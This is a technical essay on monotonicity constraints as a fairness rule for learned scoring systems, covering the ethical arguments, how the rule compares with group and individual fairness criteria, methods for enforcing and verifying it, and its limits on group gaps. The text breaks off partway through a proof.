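# Monotonicity constraints as a fairness rule for learned scoring systems

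## The constraint and the ethical case for it

A monotonicity constraint on a scoring model requires that a person's score not fall if one chosen fact about them improves and every other fact stays the same. Statisticians have used such constraints for decades to keep noisy estimates consistent with what they already know. Since about 2019, some researchers have also recommended them on moral grounds for models that help decide who gets a university place, a loan, a job or a grant.

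The usual illustration comes from law school admissions. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained a small neural network on records of American law students to predict who would pass the bar exam. The network had two inputs, undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and the score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). If a school used these predictions to choose whom to admit, an applicant with a GPA of 2.7 would rank above one with a 3.5 when both had an LSAT score of 15. Among applicants with a GPA of 2.5, one with an LSAT score of 10 would rank above one with a 15. Gradient boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, produced the same kind of reversal. Nobody had designed either model to penalize good grades, and the reversals appeared even though 19,064 training examples might seem enough for two inputs.

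The data contains hardly any examples at very low LSAT scores. In the training log of a tutorial on the same experiment for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, the average LSAT score is 36.8, with a standard deviation of 5.5. A score of 15 is about four standard deviations below that average. The lowest score in the tutorial's training set is 11, so an applicant with a 10 falls outside its range. The reversal therefore affects very few real people in this dataset. It still matters because a model in use will score whoever applies, and nobody has looked at the curve for unusual applicants.

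### What the constraint requires

Write f(x, z) for the score, where z is the chosen attribute and x stands for all the other inputs. The constraint is

f(x, z + d) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every d > 0.

For a smooth f, the constraint means that the slope in z is never negative. The inequality is reversed for attributes where more is worse, such as months behind on a bill. The constraint does not specify how much the score must change, and it allows no change at all, so a model that ignores grades satisfies a constraint on grades. A strict version, with > in place of ≥, would rule that out.

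The constraint directly orders two applicants only when all else is equal. Suppose Ana and Ben both have an LSAT score of 38, but Ana has a GPA of 3.5 and Ben has a 2.7. The model cannot score Ana lower than Ben. If Ben's LSAT score were 42, each applicant would be ahead on one attribute, and the model could rank them either way. If his LSAT score were 35, and the constraint covered both attributes, the model again could not score Ana lower than Ben. Raising Ben's GPA to 3.5 and then his LSAT score to 38 would give him Ana's record, and neither step could lower the model's score for him.

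"All else" also means all the model's other inputs, and only those. If Ana's college grades generously and the college isn't an input, the constraint still treats her 3.5 as better than Ben's 2.7. Wang and Gupta take the inputs as given, and add that it is important to have the best possible set.

The constraint is meant to express two principles. Under the first, "do not penalize good attributes," a credit card customer who pays a bill sooner should not get a worse credit score for it. Under the second, "favor the less fortunate," if two school projects asking donors for money are otherwise alike, the one at the poorer school should never score lower. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the direction of the constraint is chosen on the basis of merit in the first and need in the second. For an attribute such as income, merit and need can call for opposite directions.

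### Reasons to impose it

The first reason is that flexible models fit noise. In *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, Chen and Zhang (2023) used a simulation to show how easily noise can make average outcomes dip even when the true relation always rises. A model that follows those averages closely will learn a penalty that doesn't exist. Their curve was a logarithm, which climbs ever more slowly, and most of the cases sat near its low end. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew 10,000 cases, averaged the outcomes at each value from 0 to 4, and checked whether the averages ever dipped. They dipped in 0.7% of runs with little noise and in 24.9% with four times as much. Thinning out the cases at the high end raised the share from 3.4% to 29.8%.

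On this argument, the constraint only corrects the model where the developer knows something true about the world that the data are too sparse to show. That also explains why the loss of accuracy is often small. Wang and Gupta's accuracy on the law school data barely changed, and *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) found ranking accuracy losses typically below 0.2% on two large credit datasets.

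Biased labels are a different problem. Wang and Gupta give a toy model that predicts how highly a recruiter will rate a résumé from the candidate's years of work experience. Past recruiters gave lower ratings to candidates with very long experience, presumably because they were old, so the unconstrained model predicts lower ratings for them too. More data would not remove this dip, because it is present in the ratings themselves. The constraint overrides those ratings by preventing the predicted rating from falling as experience increases. Wang and Gupta accept that measured accuracy may fall as a result, because the test data have the same bias as the training data.

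Chen and Zhang discuss a stronger condition that compares two attributes, for instance that a recent missed payment must count for at least as much as an old one. They argue that the developer should enforce this rule for the sake of fairness even if the data suggest the opposite, because people need a chance to leave old mistakes behind. The rule then expresses a moral judgment rather than correcting for noise, so evidence can't refute it as it could refute the claim that higher grades go with a better chance of passing the bar. A constraint is coded the same way whether its basis is moral or empirical, so it is worth asking which basis a particular constraint has.

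The constraint is also a property of the scoring function itself, so it holds for every possible applicant, whatever the distribution of the data. A gap between groups, by contrast, is measured on a sample, and next year's applicants may be different. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that notions of individual fairness should work by comparison, and that any violation should be provable from finite evidence. Monotonicity does well on this test, since a single pair of inputs scored in the wrong order proves a violation.

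Wang and Gupta also think lay people can understand the constraint. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (2020) offers a sentence that a developer could give to end users before training begins: "The learned function never penalizes higher GPA and higher LSAT scores." But the claim about lay people is supported by intuitive examples, not a test with actual applicants. The sentence also omits the condition "all else equal", so an applicant could easily take it as a promise that someone with a 3.5 GPA will score higher than someone with a 2.7.

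The last argument, from Cole and Williamson's *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (2019), is about resentment. They write X for a person's ordinary attributes and A for a protected attribute such as race or sex. A person u experiences *class resentment* if f(X_u, A_u) < f(X_u, A′) for some other value A′, meaning u would have scored higher with the same record in another group. A person u experiences *score resentment* if f(X_u, A_u) < f(X′, A′) for some possible person with attributes (X′, A′), even though X_u is objectively better than X′. Their examples are a job candidate whom an employer rejects as over-qualified and a borrower whom a lender turns down for asking for less money. A score is *monotonically fair* if no possible person experiences either kind of resentment. To achieve this, the developer leaves the protected attribute out of the inputs and makes the score monotone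 in every attribute that has an agreed better direction. In practice, Cole and Williamson compare only people who differ in one such attribute.

This fits the first of Wang and Gupta's principles but is hard to reconcile with the second. Suppose poverty counts as a protected attribute and the score rises with it. Then every better-off applicant experiences class resentment by definition, since the same record would have scored higher with a poorer background. Cole and Williamson allow that such a difference may be justified, which limits what the argument can prove. If people would resent a rule, that counts against it, but the rule is sometimes still worth adopting.

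### Treatment of individuals and outcomes for groups

Wang and Gupta call their approach deontological, meaning based on duties and rules, rather than consequentialist, meaning based on results. The constraint is a rule about how a score may respond to an input, and whether a model follows it doesn't depend on who gets the places. Wang and Gupta class most earlier work on fairness in machine learning as consequentialist because it focuses on how groups fare in the aggregate.

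The simplest group criterion is *statistical parity*, which requires equal average scores, or equal selection rates, across groups. In symbols, E[f(X, Z) | Z = j] = E[f(X, Z) | Z = k] for any two groups j and k. Wang and Gupta also use a *one-sided* version, which requires only that the group meant to be favoured does no worse on average than the other.

*Equal opportunity* comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Let Y = 1 mean that a person would in fact succeed, for example by repaying a loan, and let Ŷ = 1 mean that the person gets the loan. The criterion is

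Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Equal opportunity requires that applicants who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. Hardt and colleagues prefer this to statistical parity partly because a perfect predictor always satisfies it, whereas statistical parity would rule out even a perfect predictor if repayment rates differed between groups.

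Hardt and colleagues call both criteria *oblivious* because they depend only on the joint statistics of outcome, decision and group, and not on individual attributes or the shape of the score. They therefore can't detect the law school reversal. In an extreme example from Wang and Gupta, men and women have the same distribution of heights, and a sports team takes all men above the median height and all women below it. Half of each sex gets in, so parity is perfect, even though the team rejects a tall woman for the same height that gets a man accepted.

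A monotonicity constraint, in turn, fixes the direction of effects but does not constrain error rates across groups. For this reason, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) says in a discussion of credit scoring that "a monotonicity guarantee is not a fairness guarantee". Wang and Gupta describe the two approaches as complementary and their own as "certainly not sufficient".

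The philosophical label shouldn't be given too much weight, though. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that individual and group fairness criteria reflect the same moral and political concerns at a more abstract level. Someone can also regard equal opportunity as a duty that a lender owes to people who would repay. The technical distinction is firmer, because showing a breach of monotonicity takes only a single pair of applicants, rather than the population needed to show a breach of parity.

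Like monotonicity, *individual fairness* is a criterion that compares individuals. It requires that similar people receive similar treatment. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave the standard definition, which starts from a distance d(x, y), between 0 and 1, that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. A decision rule M assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and D measures the difference between two people's sets of probabilities. The rule is individually fair if this difference is never greater than the distance between the people, so that D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair.

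Individual fairness doesn't determine which applicants should be favored, because the distance is symmetric: d(x, y) = d(y, x). Suppose applicants differ only in GPA, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the distance between two of them is the gap in GPA divided by 4. A college that admits each applicant with probability GPA/4 is individually fair, since any two applicants' chances differ by exactly the distance between them. Admitting each applicant with probability 1 − GPA/4 is also individually fair, because the gaps stay the same size, but an applicant with a 4.0 then has no chance of getting in. Dwork and colleagues leave the direction open on purpose. They note that, using the same measure of creditworthiness, one advertiser may want people with low credit and another may want people with good credit.

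Monotonicity doesn't imply individual fairness either. A hard cutoff at a GPA of 3.0 is monotone, but it treats a 2.99 and a 3.00 as differently as a 0 and a 4. Cole and Williamson suggest combining the two conditions, which would exclude the upside-down rule and, with a suitable distance measure, the hard cutoff. Some unfair systems would still satisfy both conditions. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes an admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. This system satisfies individual fairness because it treats similar people similarly, and it is also monotone because its output never changes.

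*Meritocratic fairness* is the criterion most easily mistaken for monotonicity. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) define it in *Fairness in Learning* as never favouring a worse applicant over a better one, where "better" means having a higher expected outcome, such as a higher chance of repaying, rather than a better record. They expect that a better record will not always mean a higher expected outcome, and suggest that SAT scores might deserve less weight in a wealthy population that hires tutors than in a working-class one that doesn't.

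Wang and Gupta illustrate the disagreement with an imagined large university that gives every student a GPA of 2.7. If its graduates do well at the bar exam, then in a model with only GPA and LSAT scores as inputs, a 2.7 may truly predict a higher chance of success than a 3.0, even without noise or biased labels. Given these inputs, meritocratic fairness requires the model to score a 2.7 above a 3.0, which monotonicity forbids. Neither answer is attractive, since meritocratic fairness marks down a student with a 3.0 because of another university's grading policy, while monotonicity discards real information about the students with a 2.7. The sensible remedy is to make the university an input, after which the two criteria can agree.

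### Whether an arbitrary score wrongs anyone

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is usually not morally wrong in itself. If they are right, calling the law school model's ranking arbitrary is not enough to show that it wrongs the applicant with a 3.5, who loses out because of a kink in a curve.

They argue that a lender that uses a badly fitted model, and so turns away someone who would have repaid, may annoy that applicant but doesn't wrong them. The lender has chosen a poor tool for making money, but it owes applicants no duty to pursue its profits efficiently. Appealing to the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't help, on this view, because people are alike only relative to some purpose, so the appeal only repeats that the tool serves its purpose badly. Rejecting someone because of race is wrong, but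 for reasons unrelated to arbitrariness.

Creel and Hellman object to arbitrary rules when they are applied at scale. If many lenders use one model, or different models trained on the same data, the same person may be rejected everywhere. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Monotonicity does little to prevent such exclusion, because every lender in a country could adopt the same monotone model and turn away the same people. Creel and Hellman's remedy is to pick at random, for each decision, from a set of models that perform about equally well.

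Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, dispute the first half of this. They argue that when the stakes are high, an arbitrary decision disrespects the people subject to it, and that decision makers owe some justification for their scheme even if applicants can try elsewhere. That seems right about jobs and university places. But the argument supports much more than monotonicity. In their example of an arbitrary rule, a coach picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. A monotonicity constraint would not apply to that rule, because colours have no order.

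Creel and Hellman themselves grant a point that supports a narrower reply. They say an employer who announces certain criteria may wrong applicants by deciding on others, because the applicants relied on the announcement. But Creel and Hellman are unsure how far such reliance binds the employer. A law school that tells students good grades will help them encourages them to work for years on that understanding. If its model then lowers some students' scores for a higher GPA, those students have a valid complaint that the school broke its assurance, even if the model is excellent at predicting who passes the bar. This argument supports "do not penalize good attributes" wherever an institution has announced what counts as good. "Favor the less fortunate" has to rest on a claim of need instead, and a model that ranks richer schools above poorer ones can violate it without being arbitrary.

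## How a model is made monotone and how this is checked

Most developers who want a monotone model start from a type of model where the constraint reduces to simple conditions on the parameters, such as one not exceeding another. Training can enforce these conditions directly, so nobody has to search the finished model for violations. Training without the constraint and checking afterwards is much harder.

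### Additive models

An additive model gives each attribute its own curve and adds up the results:

score = α + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_k(x_k).

GPA affects the score only through the GPA curve, so the score is monotone in GPA exactly when that curve never falls. In TensorFlow Lattice, the library that Unofficial Google Data Science describes, each curve consists of straight lines between fixed points called knots. Training sets the height of the curve at each knot, and the curve never falls if no height is lower than the one before it.

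An ordinary training step can break this order. Suppose the GPA curve has knots at 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0, and a step leaves the heights at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The library then moves them to the nearest set of heights that is in order, which is 0.2, 0.45 and 0.45. This correction is called a projection. Training continues from the corrected heights, and the library repeats the projection after every step, so the final curve is in order too.

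The constraint rules out dips caused by noise, so the developer can use many knots to fit a finer curve with little risk of overfitting.

The weakness of an additive model is that attributes can't interact. An extra half point of GPA adds the same amount to the score whether the applicant's LSAT score is 20 or 45.

### Neural networks

In a neural network, an input reaches the score along many paths, and a negative weight anywhere on a path can reverse its effect. Cole and Williamson therefore require positive weights on every path that starts from a constrained input. In the first layer, only the weights on constrained inputs must be positive. In later layers, every weight must be positive because any of them may carry the effect of a constrained input. For an attribute where more is worse, its first-layer weights must be negative instead.

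Training can normally make weights negative, so Cole and Williamson let it adjust an unrestricted number w and use τ(w) as the weight, where τ(w) = w if w > 1 and τ(w) = e^(w−1) otherwise. If w falls to −2, the weight is still about 0.05. Other transformations also work. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a paper on modelling materials, squares the number.

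That paper also gives a short layer-by-layer proof that the method works. If an applicant's GPA rises and everything else stays fixed, the total in each first-layer unit can't fall, because the unit multiplies the GPA by a positive weight. The unit then applies an activation function, and nearly all common activation functions are non-decreasing, so its output can't fall either. Each second-layer unit adds up these outputs, again with positive weights, so the same reasoning applies there and in every later layer, up to the score.

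Requiring positive weights makes a network less flexible. The most common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU and positive weights, the score can only be a convex function of the constrained inputs, meaning that its slope can get steeper but never flatter. Such a network cannot represent a score that rises by 20 points between a GPA of 2.0 and 3.0 and by 5 points between 3.0 and 4.0. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) gives this as the reason the oldest and simplest monotone networks often fit badly.

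Sources disagree about how much this matters for the unconstrained inputs. Unofficial Google Data Science calls such networks inflexible and says they lose much of the benefit of deep learning, because a constraint on a single attribute restricts all the later layers. Cole and Williamson report that the network can still fit arbitrary functions despite this restriction, as long as the first layer is free.

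Much of the difference probably comes from the activation function. Cole and Williamson use tanh, an S-shaped function for which −tanh(u) = tanh(−u). A network with one hidden layer therefore doesn't need negative weights after that layer, because flipping signs in the first layer has the same effect, and this is allowed for the unconstrained inputs. ReLU has no such symmetry, so a ReLU network with positive later weights is convex in the unconstrained inputs too. *Canonical Representations* describes the method of Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), which combines three non-decreasing activation functions in one network so that it can approximate any continuous monotone function.

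### Lattices

A lattice model stores a score for each corner of the space of inputs and interpolates between the corners. With GPA and LSAT scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 as x₁ and x₂, the four corner values are θ₀₀, θ₀₁, θ₁₀ and θ₁₁, where the first digit is the GPA. The score is

(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)θ₀₀ + (1 − x₁)x₂θ₀₁ + x₁(1 − x₂)θ₁₀ + x₁x₂θ₁₁.

The model's slope in GPA is (1 − x₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁), a weighted average of the gains from GPA at the lowest and highest LSAT scores. If neither gain is negative, the slope can't be negative at any LSAT score, so two inequalities guarantee monotonicity in GPA. The model can still make GPA count for more among applicants with high LSAT scores.

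Each extra attribute doubles the number of corners in a lattice, so 20 attributes would need 1,048,576 values. To avoid this, developers fit many small lattices, each on a few attributes, and combine them.

### Boosted trees

Gradient boosted trees are the usual choice for tables of applicant data. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* compares three libraries for building them, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which all support monotonicity constraints on numeric attributes. The developer supplies a direction for each attribute. In XGBoost, the setting (1, −1) means the score may only rise with the first attribute and only fall with the second.

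A tree divides applicants into groups by repeated splits and gives each group a value. *RUMBoost* (2024) describes the simplest safeguard, for models of how people choose between options. The algorithm considers a split on a constrained attribute only if the resulting values are in the right order. Suppose the first split is at a GPA of 3.0, and the data suggest a value of 0.3 below it and 0.6 above it. The algorithm can use this split, but if the values were reversed, it would look for another.

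That safeguard isn't enough on its own. Suppose the second split divides the low-GPA group at an LSAT score of 40, and fitting the data would give 0.1 to those below 40 and 0.7 to those above. This split is in order too. But an applicant with a GPA of 2.9 and an LSAT score of 42 would get 0.7, while one with a GPA of 3.1 and the same LSAT score would get 0.6.

The algorithm therefore also needs bounds on later values. In 2020, LightGBM set the bound at the midpoint of 0.3 and 0.6, which is 0.45. Groups that later splits created on the low-GPA side could get at most 0.45, and those on the high-GPA side at least 0.45. The 0.7 in the example becomes 0.45, so the order holds. The full model adds up many such trees, and since none of them falls as GPA rises, their sum can't fall either.

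The midpoint is stricter than necessary. In *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) start from the same values of 0.3 and 0.6 and point out that the left side only has to stay below the values on the right, so a ceiling of 0.6 would be enough in the tree above. The ceiling has to change if the right side splits again. In their example, the right side splits into groups with values of 0.5 and 0.8, and a group on the left has a true value of 0.7. The midpoint rule gives that left group 0.45, and a single updated ceiling gives it 0.5. An algorithm that tracks which groups differ only in the constrained attribute can give it 0.7, because the relevant group on the right is the one at 0.8.

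The gain was small in tests on American census records, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Compared with LightGBM's rule, the best alternative reduced prediction error (measured by the loss that training minimizes) by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% later.

Constraints can also make trees too simple. XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* warns that the library's faster algorithms consider only a limited number of split points, and that the constraint may rule out all of them. The tree then stops growing earlier than it needs to. The page suggests allowing more split points.

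None of these methods tests whether the chosen direction is right. In a simulated example on XGBoost's page, the outcome rises overall with an attribute but has real waves along the way, which the constrained model flattens. The choice of direction matters even more when nobody makes it deliberately. Driverless AI, a commercial product from H2O, assigns a positive constraint, a negative one or none based on how each attribute correlates with the outcome, according to its documentation page *Monotonicity Constraints*. That may be sensible for house prices, but if recruiters' ratings were biased strongly enough against long experience, the automatic constraint would ensure that more experience never raised an applicant's score, other attributes being equal.

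### Repair after training

A developer can also correct a finished curve. The standard method for a single attribute, pooling adjacent violators, looks for neighbouring values in the wrong order and replaces them with their average. Suppose a model's average scores for five GPA bands, from lowest to highest and with equally many applicants in each, are

0.30, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.80.

The second and third values are out of order, so both become 0.55. That is still more than the fourth value, 0.40, so the method pools all three and gives each the average of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The result is

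0.30, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80.

No other non-decreasing sequence is closer to the original in squared error. If the bands had different numbers of applicants, the averages would be weighted by those numbers. This is the same operation as the projection in the additive model, but done once at the end instead of after every step.

Repair is harder with several attributes. Correcting the average score in each GPA band doesn't correct the model among applicants with the same LSAT score, and correcting GPA separately at each LSAT score can break monotonicity in LSAT. The repair also applies only to one fitted model, so the developer has to repeat it after retraining.

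*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* notes that machine learning practitioners also use this kind of fitting, known as isotonic regression, to convert a model's scores into probabilities. The resulting probability never falls as the score rises, but it can still fall as GPA rises, because the conversion doesn't change the ranking of applicants except by creating ties. A developer who reports that a model "uses isotonic regression" therefore hasn't shown that the model is monotone in GPA.

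### When one attribute must count for more than another

Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, use the term pairwise monotonicity for rules that compare two attributes, like the one about recent and old missed payments, and distinguish a weak form from a strong one. Let f be the predicted risk of default, let b be the attribute that should count for more and g the one that should count for less. Both forms require that

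f(b, g + c) ≤ f(b + c, g) for every c > 0,

with all other attributes fixed. In the strong form, this has to hold for all values of b and g. In the weak form, it has to hold only where b = g.

According to Chen and Ye, missed payments need only the weak form. If someone has one recent and one old missed payment, another recent one must raise the predicted risk at least as much as another old one. The comparison is less clear for someone with five recent ones and no old ones, since a sixth recent one may add little information. Chen and Ye use criminal records as an example of the strong form, because they hold that an additional felony is always more serious than an additional misdemeanour.

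Ordinary monotonicity doesn't guarantee either form. Chen and Ye give an example with two counts, payments more than 60 days late and payments 30 to 59 days late. Their additive model predicts these risks of default:

| Payments over 60 days late | Payments 30–59 days late | True risk | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
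| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The additive model is monotone in both attributes, and it fits the training data perfectly if they contain nobody with one late payment of each kind. But it gives such a borrower a risk of 0.50, which the borrower could lower to 0.40 by letting the less serious delay run past 60 days. Chen and Ye add that borrowers who understood this would avoid the combination, so the mistake might never show up in later data.

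The additive form is generally unsuitable, however much data is available. Under the strong form of the constraint, the curve for the more serious attribute must be at least as steep at its flattest point as the other curve is at its steepest. If the curve for the more serious attribute is flat anywhere, the less serious attribute can't affect the score. Chen and Ye therefore put such attributes together in one small network and keep separate curves for the rest.

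One way to encourage a model to be monotone is to add a penalty for violations to the training loss. The penalty makes violations less likely but may not eliminate them. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation* points out that the remaining violations depend on the input and are difficult to audit. A model trained this way therefore needs a separate check.

### Checking a trained model

To check a network exactly, a verifier makes two copies of it and searches for a pair of inputs, identical except that the second has a higher GPA, where the second gets a lower score. In a ReLU network, each unit is either on or off, and once these states are fixed, the network is linear and the search is easy. But 50 units can have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of states, about a thousand trillion, in each copy. Good solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, though not always.

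Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that checking whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. A single pair of inputs is enough to show that a network isn't monotone, but there may be no proof of monotonicity short enough to check quickly. The problem is as hard as any in co-NP, so unless P = NP, no method can be fast on every network.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a short new version of the proof. It starts from the famously hard problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. The proof converts the formula into a ReLU network g(z), with values between 0 and 1, that is zero everywhere if no assignment works and positive somewhere if one does. It then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and sets the final output to ReLU(g(z) − t). If g is zero everywhere,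 so is the output, and the network is monotone in t, meaning its output never decreases as t rises. If g(z) equals some positive number c, the output falls from c at t = 0 to zero at t = c. A quick way to check whether the network is monotone in t would therefore also be a quick way to decide whether the formula can be made true.

The 2026 paper also shows that monotonicity is even harder to check in networks with the usual S-shaped activation functions. The task is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials is true for all real numbers, a problem that is probably outside co-NP.

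These results concern the worst case. A verifier can check a small network with two inputs, like the one for law school admissions, and some developers do train networks without constraints and then verify them. But the results explain why so much effort has gone into models that are monotone by construction. Cole and Williamson's network uses an S-shaped function, which puts it in the harder category, yet an auditor only has to check the signs of its weights. A network with some negative weights may also be monotone, but confirming this requires the computationally intensive search.

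In *SMiLE*, Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025) combine training with verification. They surround the inner part of a network with two much simpler functions, a lower and an upper bound, and cut off any value that falls outside them. A solver then looks for violations using only the bounds, which keeps the search manageable. Whenever it finds one, training adjusts the parameters to remove it. If a search at the end finds no violation, the network is monotone over the whole permitted range of inputs. If the procedure runs out of steps first, the developer gets only an upper limit on how large the remaining violations can be. The method may also be stricter than necessary, since the bounds can allow violations that the network itself would never produce. Francobaldi and colleagues tested monotonicity only on synthetic data, so it is still unclear how well the method would work for real applicants.

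Auditors often can't see inside the model. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) presents a test for this situation. The method runs the model on randomly chosen inputs and trains a decision tree to imitate its decisions. A solver then finds a pair of inputs that the tree puts in the wrong order, and the method tries the pair on the real model. If the real model also gets the order wrong, the auditor has proof of a violation. If not, the method adds the pair to the tree's training data, retrains the tree to imitate the model better, and searches again. In tests on 90 models, the method was better at finding violations than random testing.

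Their example is a small decision tree for loans, trained on five customers. In the training data, loans never get smaller as income or contract length increases, and the tree classifies all five customers correctly. But it assigns a high loan to someone with an income of $30,000 and a contract length of 9, and only a medium loan to someone with the same income and a contract length of 10. Neither the training data nor the tree's accuracy on them would have revealed this.

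Finding no violation is much weaker evidence than finding one. If the solver finds none, this shows only that the imitation is monotone. Random testing can also miss violations. If one pair in 100,000 is in the wrong order, 10,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of finding none.

Plots can be misleading too. Those in XGBoost's documentation show the effect of each attribute with all the others set to their averages, and many developers plot effects the same way. For the law school model, this would mean plotting GPA at an LSAT score of about 37, which could miss the reversal in GPA's effect that appeared at a score of 15.

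### What the certificate covers

Even a perfect certificate covers only the function from the model's inputs to the score, and computing those inputs can break the guarantee. Suppose an admissions model uses final-year GPA and improvement since the first year, and its score never falls as either increases. One student's GPA rose from 2.5 to 3.5, and another's from 3.4 to 3.5. The first student improved more and has the same final GPA, so the model can't score her lower and may well score her higher, even though the second student had better grades in the first year and equal grades in the last.

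*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation* gives the condition for avoiding this. The whole chain is monotone if every computed attribute is monotone in the raw records and the model is monotone in the computed attributes. Averages, maximums and counts of missed payments are monotone in the raw records, but differences such as "improvement" are not. H2O's software can constrain how attributes are constructed as well as the model, so an auditor should ask which of the two a certificate covers.

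A more serious limit, which careful use of the constraint can't remove, is that attributes often change together. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine learning library, a monotonicity constraint can't guarantee the order of two cases if other attributes also differ. In real life they usually do. Suppose a student with a GPA of 3.6 after ten courses takes advanced calculus and gets a 3.0. Her GPA drops to about 3.55. If the model also counts advanced courses, one input has gone up and another down, so her score may move either way. If the model doesn't count them, the constraint on GPA guarantees that taking the harder course can't raise her score.

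So the promise "better grades never hurt you" is true of the model but may still be bad advice for a student choosing courses, because she can't change one input without changing others.

Dropping the condition "all else equal" doesn't solve this. Sharma and Wehrheim define a version of monotonicity in which the other attributes may change in any way. Two applicants with the same GPA would then each have to score at least as high as the other, so their scores would be equal, and the model would have to ignore everything except GPA. Constraining particular combinations of attributes is more promising. Under the rules in Wurm's 2025 paper, a developer could require, for instance, that an extra advanced course never lowers the score if GPA drops by no more than 0.1. But then someone has to decide how much GPA a hard course is worth, which is the sort of judgment that a separate constraint on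 each attribute avoids.

The certificate also covers only the score, not the decisions based on it. A fixed cutoff preserves the order, since a higher score can't turn an acceptance into a rejection. But if the cutoff changes or the model is replaced halfway through the season, an applicant scored in March may do worse than a weaker one scored in April, even if both versions of the model are monotone. And if an employer's model produces a list of candidates for a manager, the manager can still reject the best of them for being over-qualified.

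## What the guarantee proves about differences between groups

If a model's score may never fall as poverty rises, every poorer applicant scores at least as high as a richer one with the same record. Poorer applicants may still score lower on average.

Suppose a college scores applicants from 0 to 100, using only their background and whether they took advanced courses.

| | Richer applicants | Poorer applicants |
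|---|---|---|
| Score without advanced courses | 40 | 45 |
| Score with advanced courses | 80 | 85 |
| Share who took advanced courses | 70% | 20% |
| Average score | 68 | 53 |

The richer group's average is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68, and the poorer group's is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 45 = 53. Each poorer applicant gets 5 points more than a richer one with the same courses, yet the poorer group's average is 15 points lower.

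This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. Wang and Gupta use the paradox to show that monotonicity doesn't guarantee one-sided statistical parity.

The gap has two parts. Let j be the richer group and k the poorer one, and let p_j(x) be the share of group j with record x. Then

E[f | j] − E[f | k] = Σ p_j(x)[f(x, j) − f(x, k)] + Σ [p_j(x) − p_k(x)] f(x, k).

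The first sum, here −5, measures how differently the model treats people with the same record. The second, here +20, measures how the groups' records differ. The constraint on poverty ensures that the first sum is never positive, but it doesn't limit the second. Economists have split gaps this way since 1973, using the name Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) calls the two parts the structure effect and the composition effect.

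The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives figures for the six largest departments, which together admitted 45% of the men and 30% of the women who applied. But four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men, and one of those four admitted 82% of the women and 62% of the men. Only 133 of the 1,835 women had applied to the two departments that admitted more than half of their applicants. Freedman and colleagues calculate that if men and women had applied to each department in the same proportions, the average admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women.

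Berkeley's admission rates weren't quite monotone, since two departments admitted men at a slightly higher rate than women. Raising women's rates in those departments to match men's would have removed both violations, but the overall rate for women would have risen only to about 32%.

Whether such a gap is unfair depends on where it comes from. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) uses the Berkeley case to warn against overall averages, which hide what happened in each department. But *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that the original study also blamed women's upbringing and education for steering them toward crowded and poorly funded fields. On that view, the outcome can be unfair even if every department treated its applicants fairly. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) likewise traces the gap to screening at earlier stages of education.

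The same question arises for the advanced courses. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes a criterion called conditional statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who match on a set of legitimate attributes. A monotonicity constraint on poverty is a one-sided version of this that treats all the model's other inputs as legitimate. Treating advanced courses as legitimate is a strong assumption if the poorer applicants' schools don't offer them.

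### How large the gap can be

Wang and Gupta's Lemma 1 limits the gap. Suppose that scores are never negative and that group k never scores lower than group j with the same record, so f(x, j) ≤ f(x, k) for every x. Let C be the largest value of p_j(x)/p_k(x), which is the ratio at the record where group j is most over-represented. Then

E[f | j] ≤ C · E[f | k].

The proof takes four lines:

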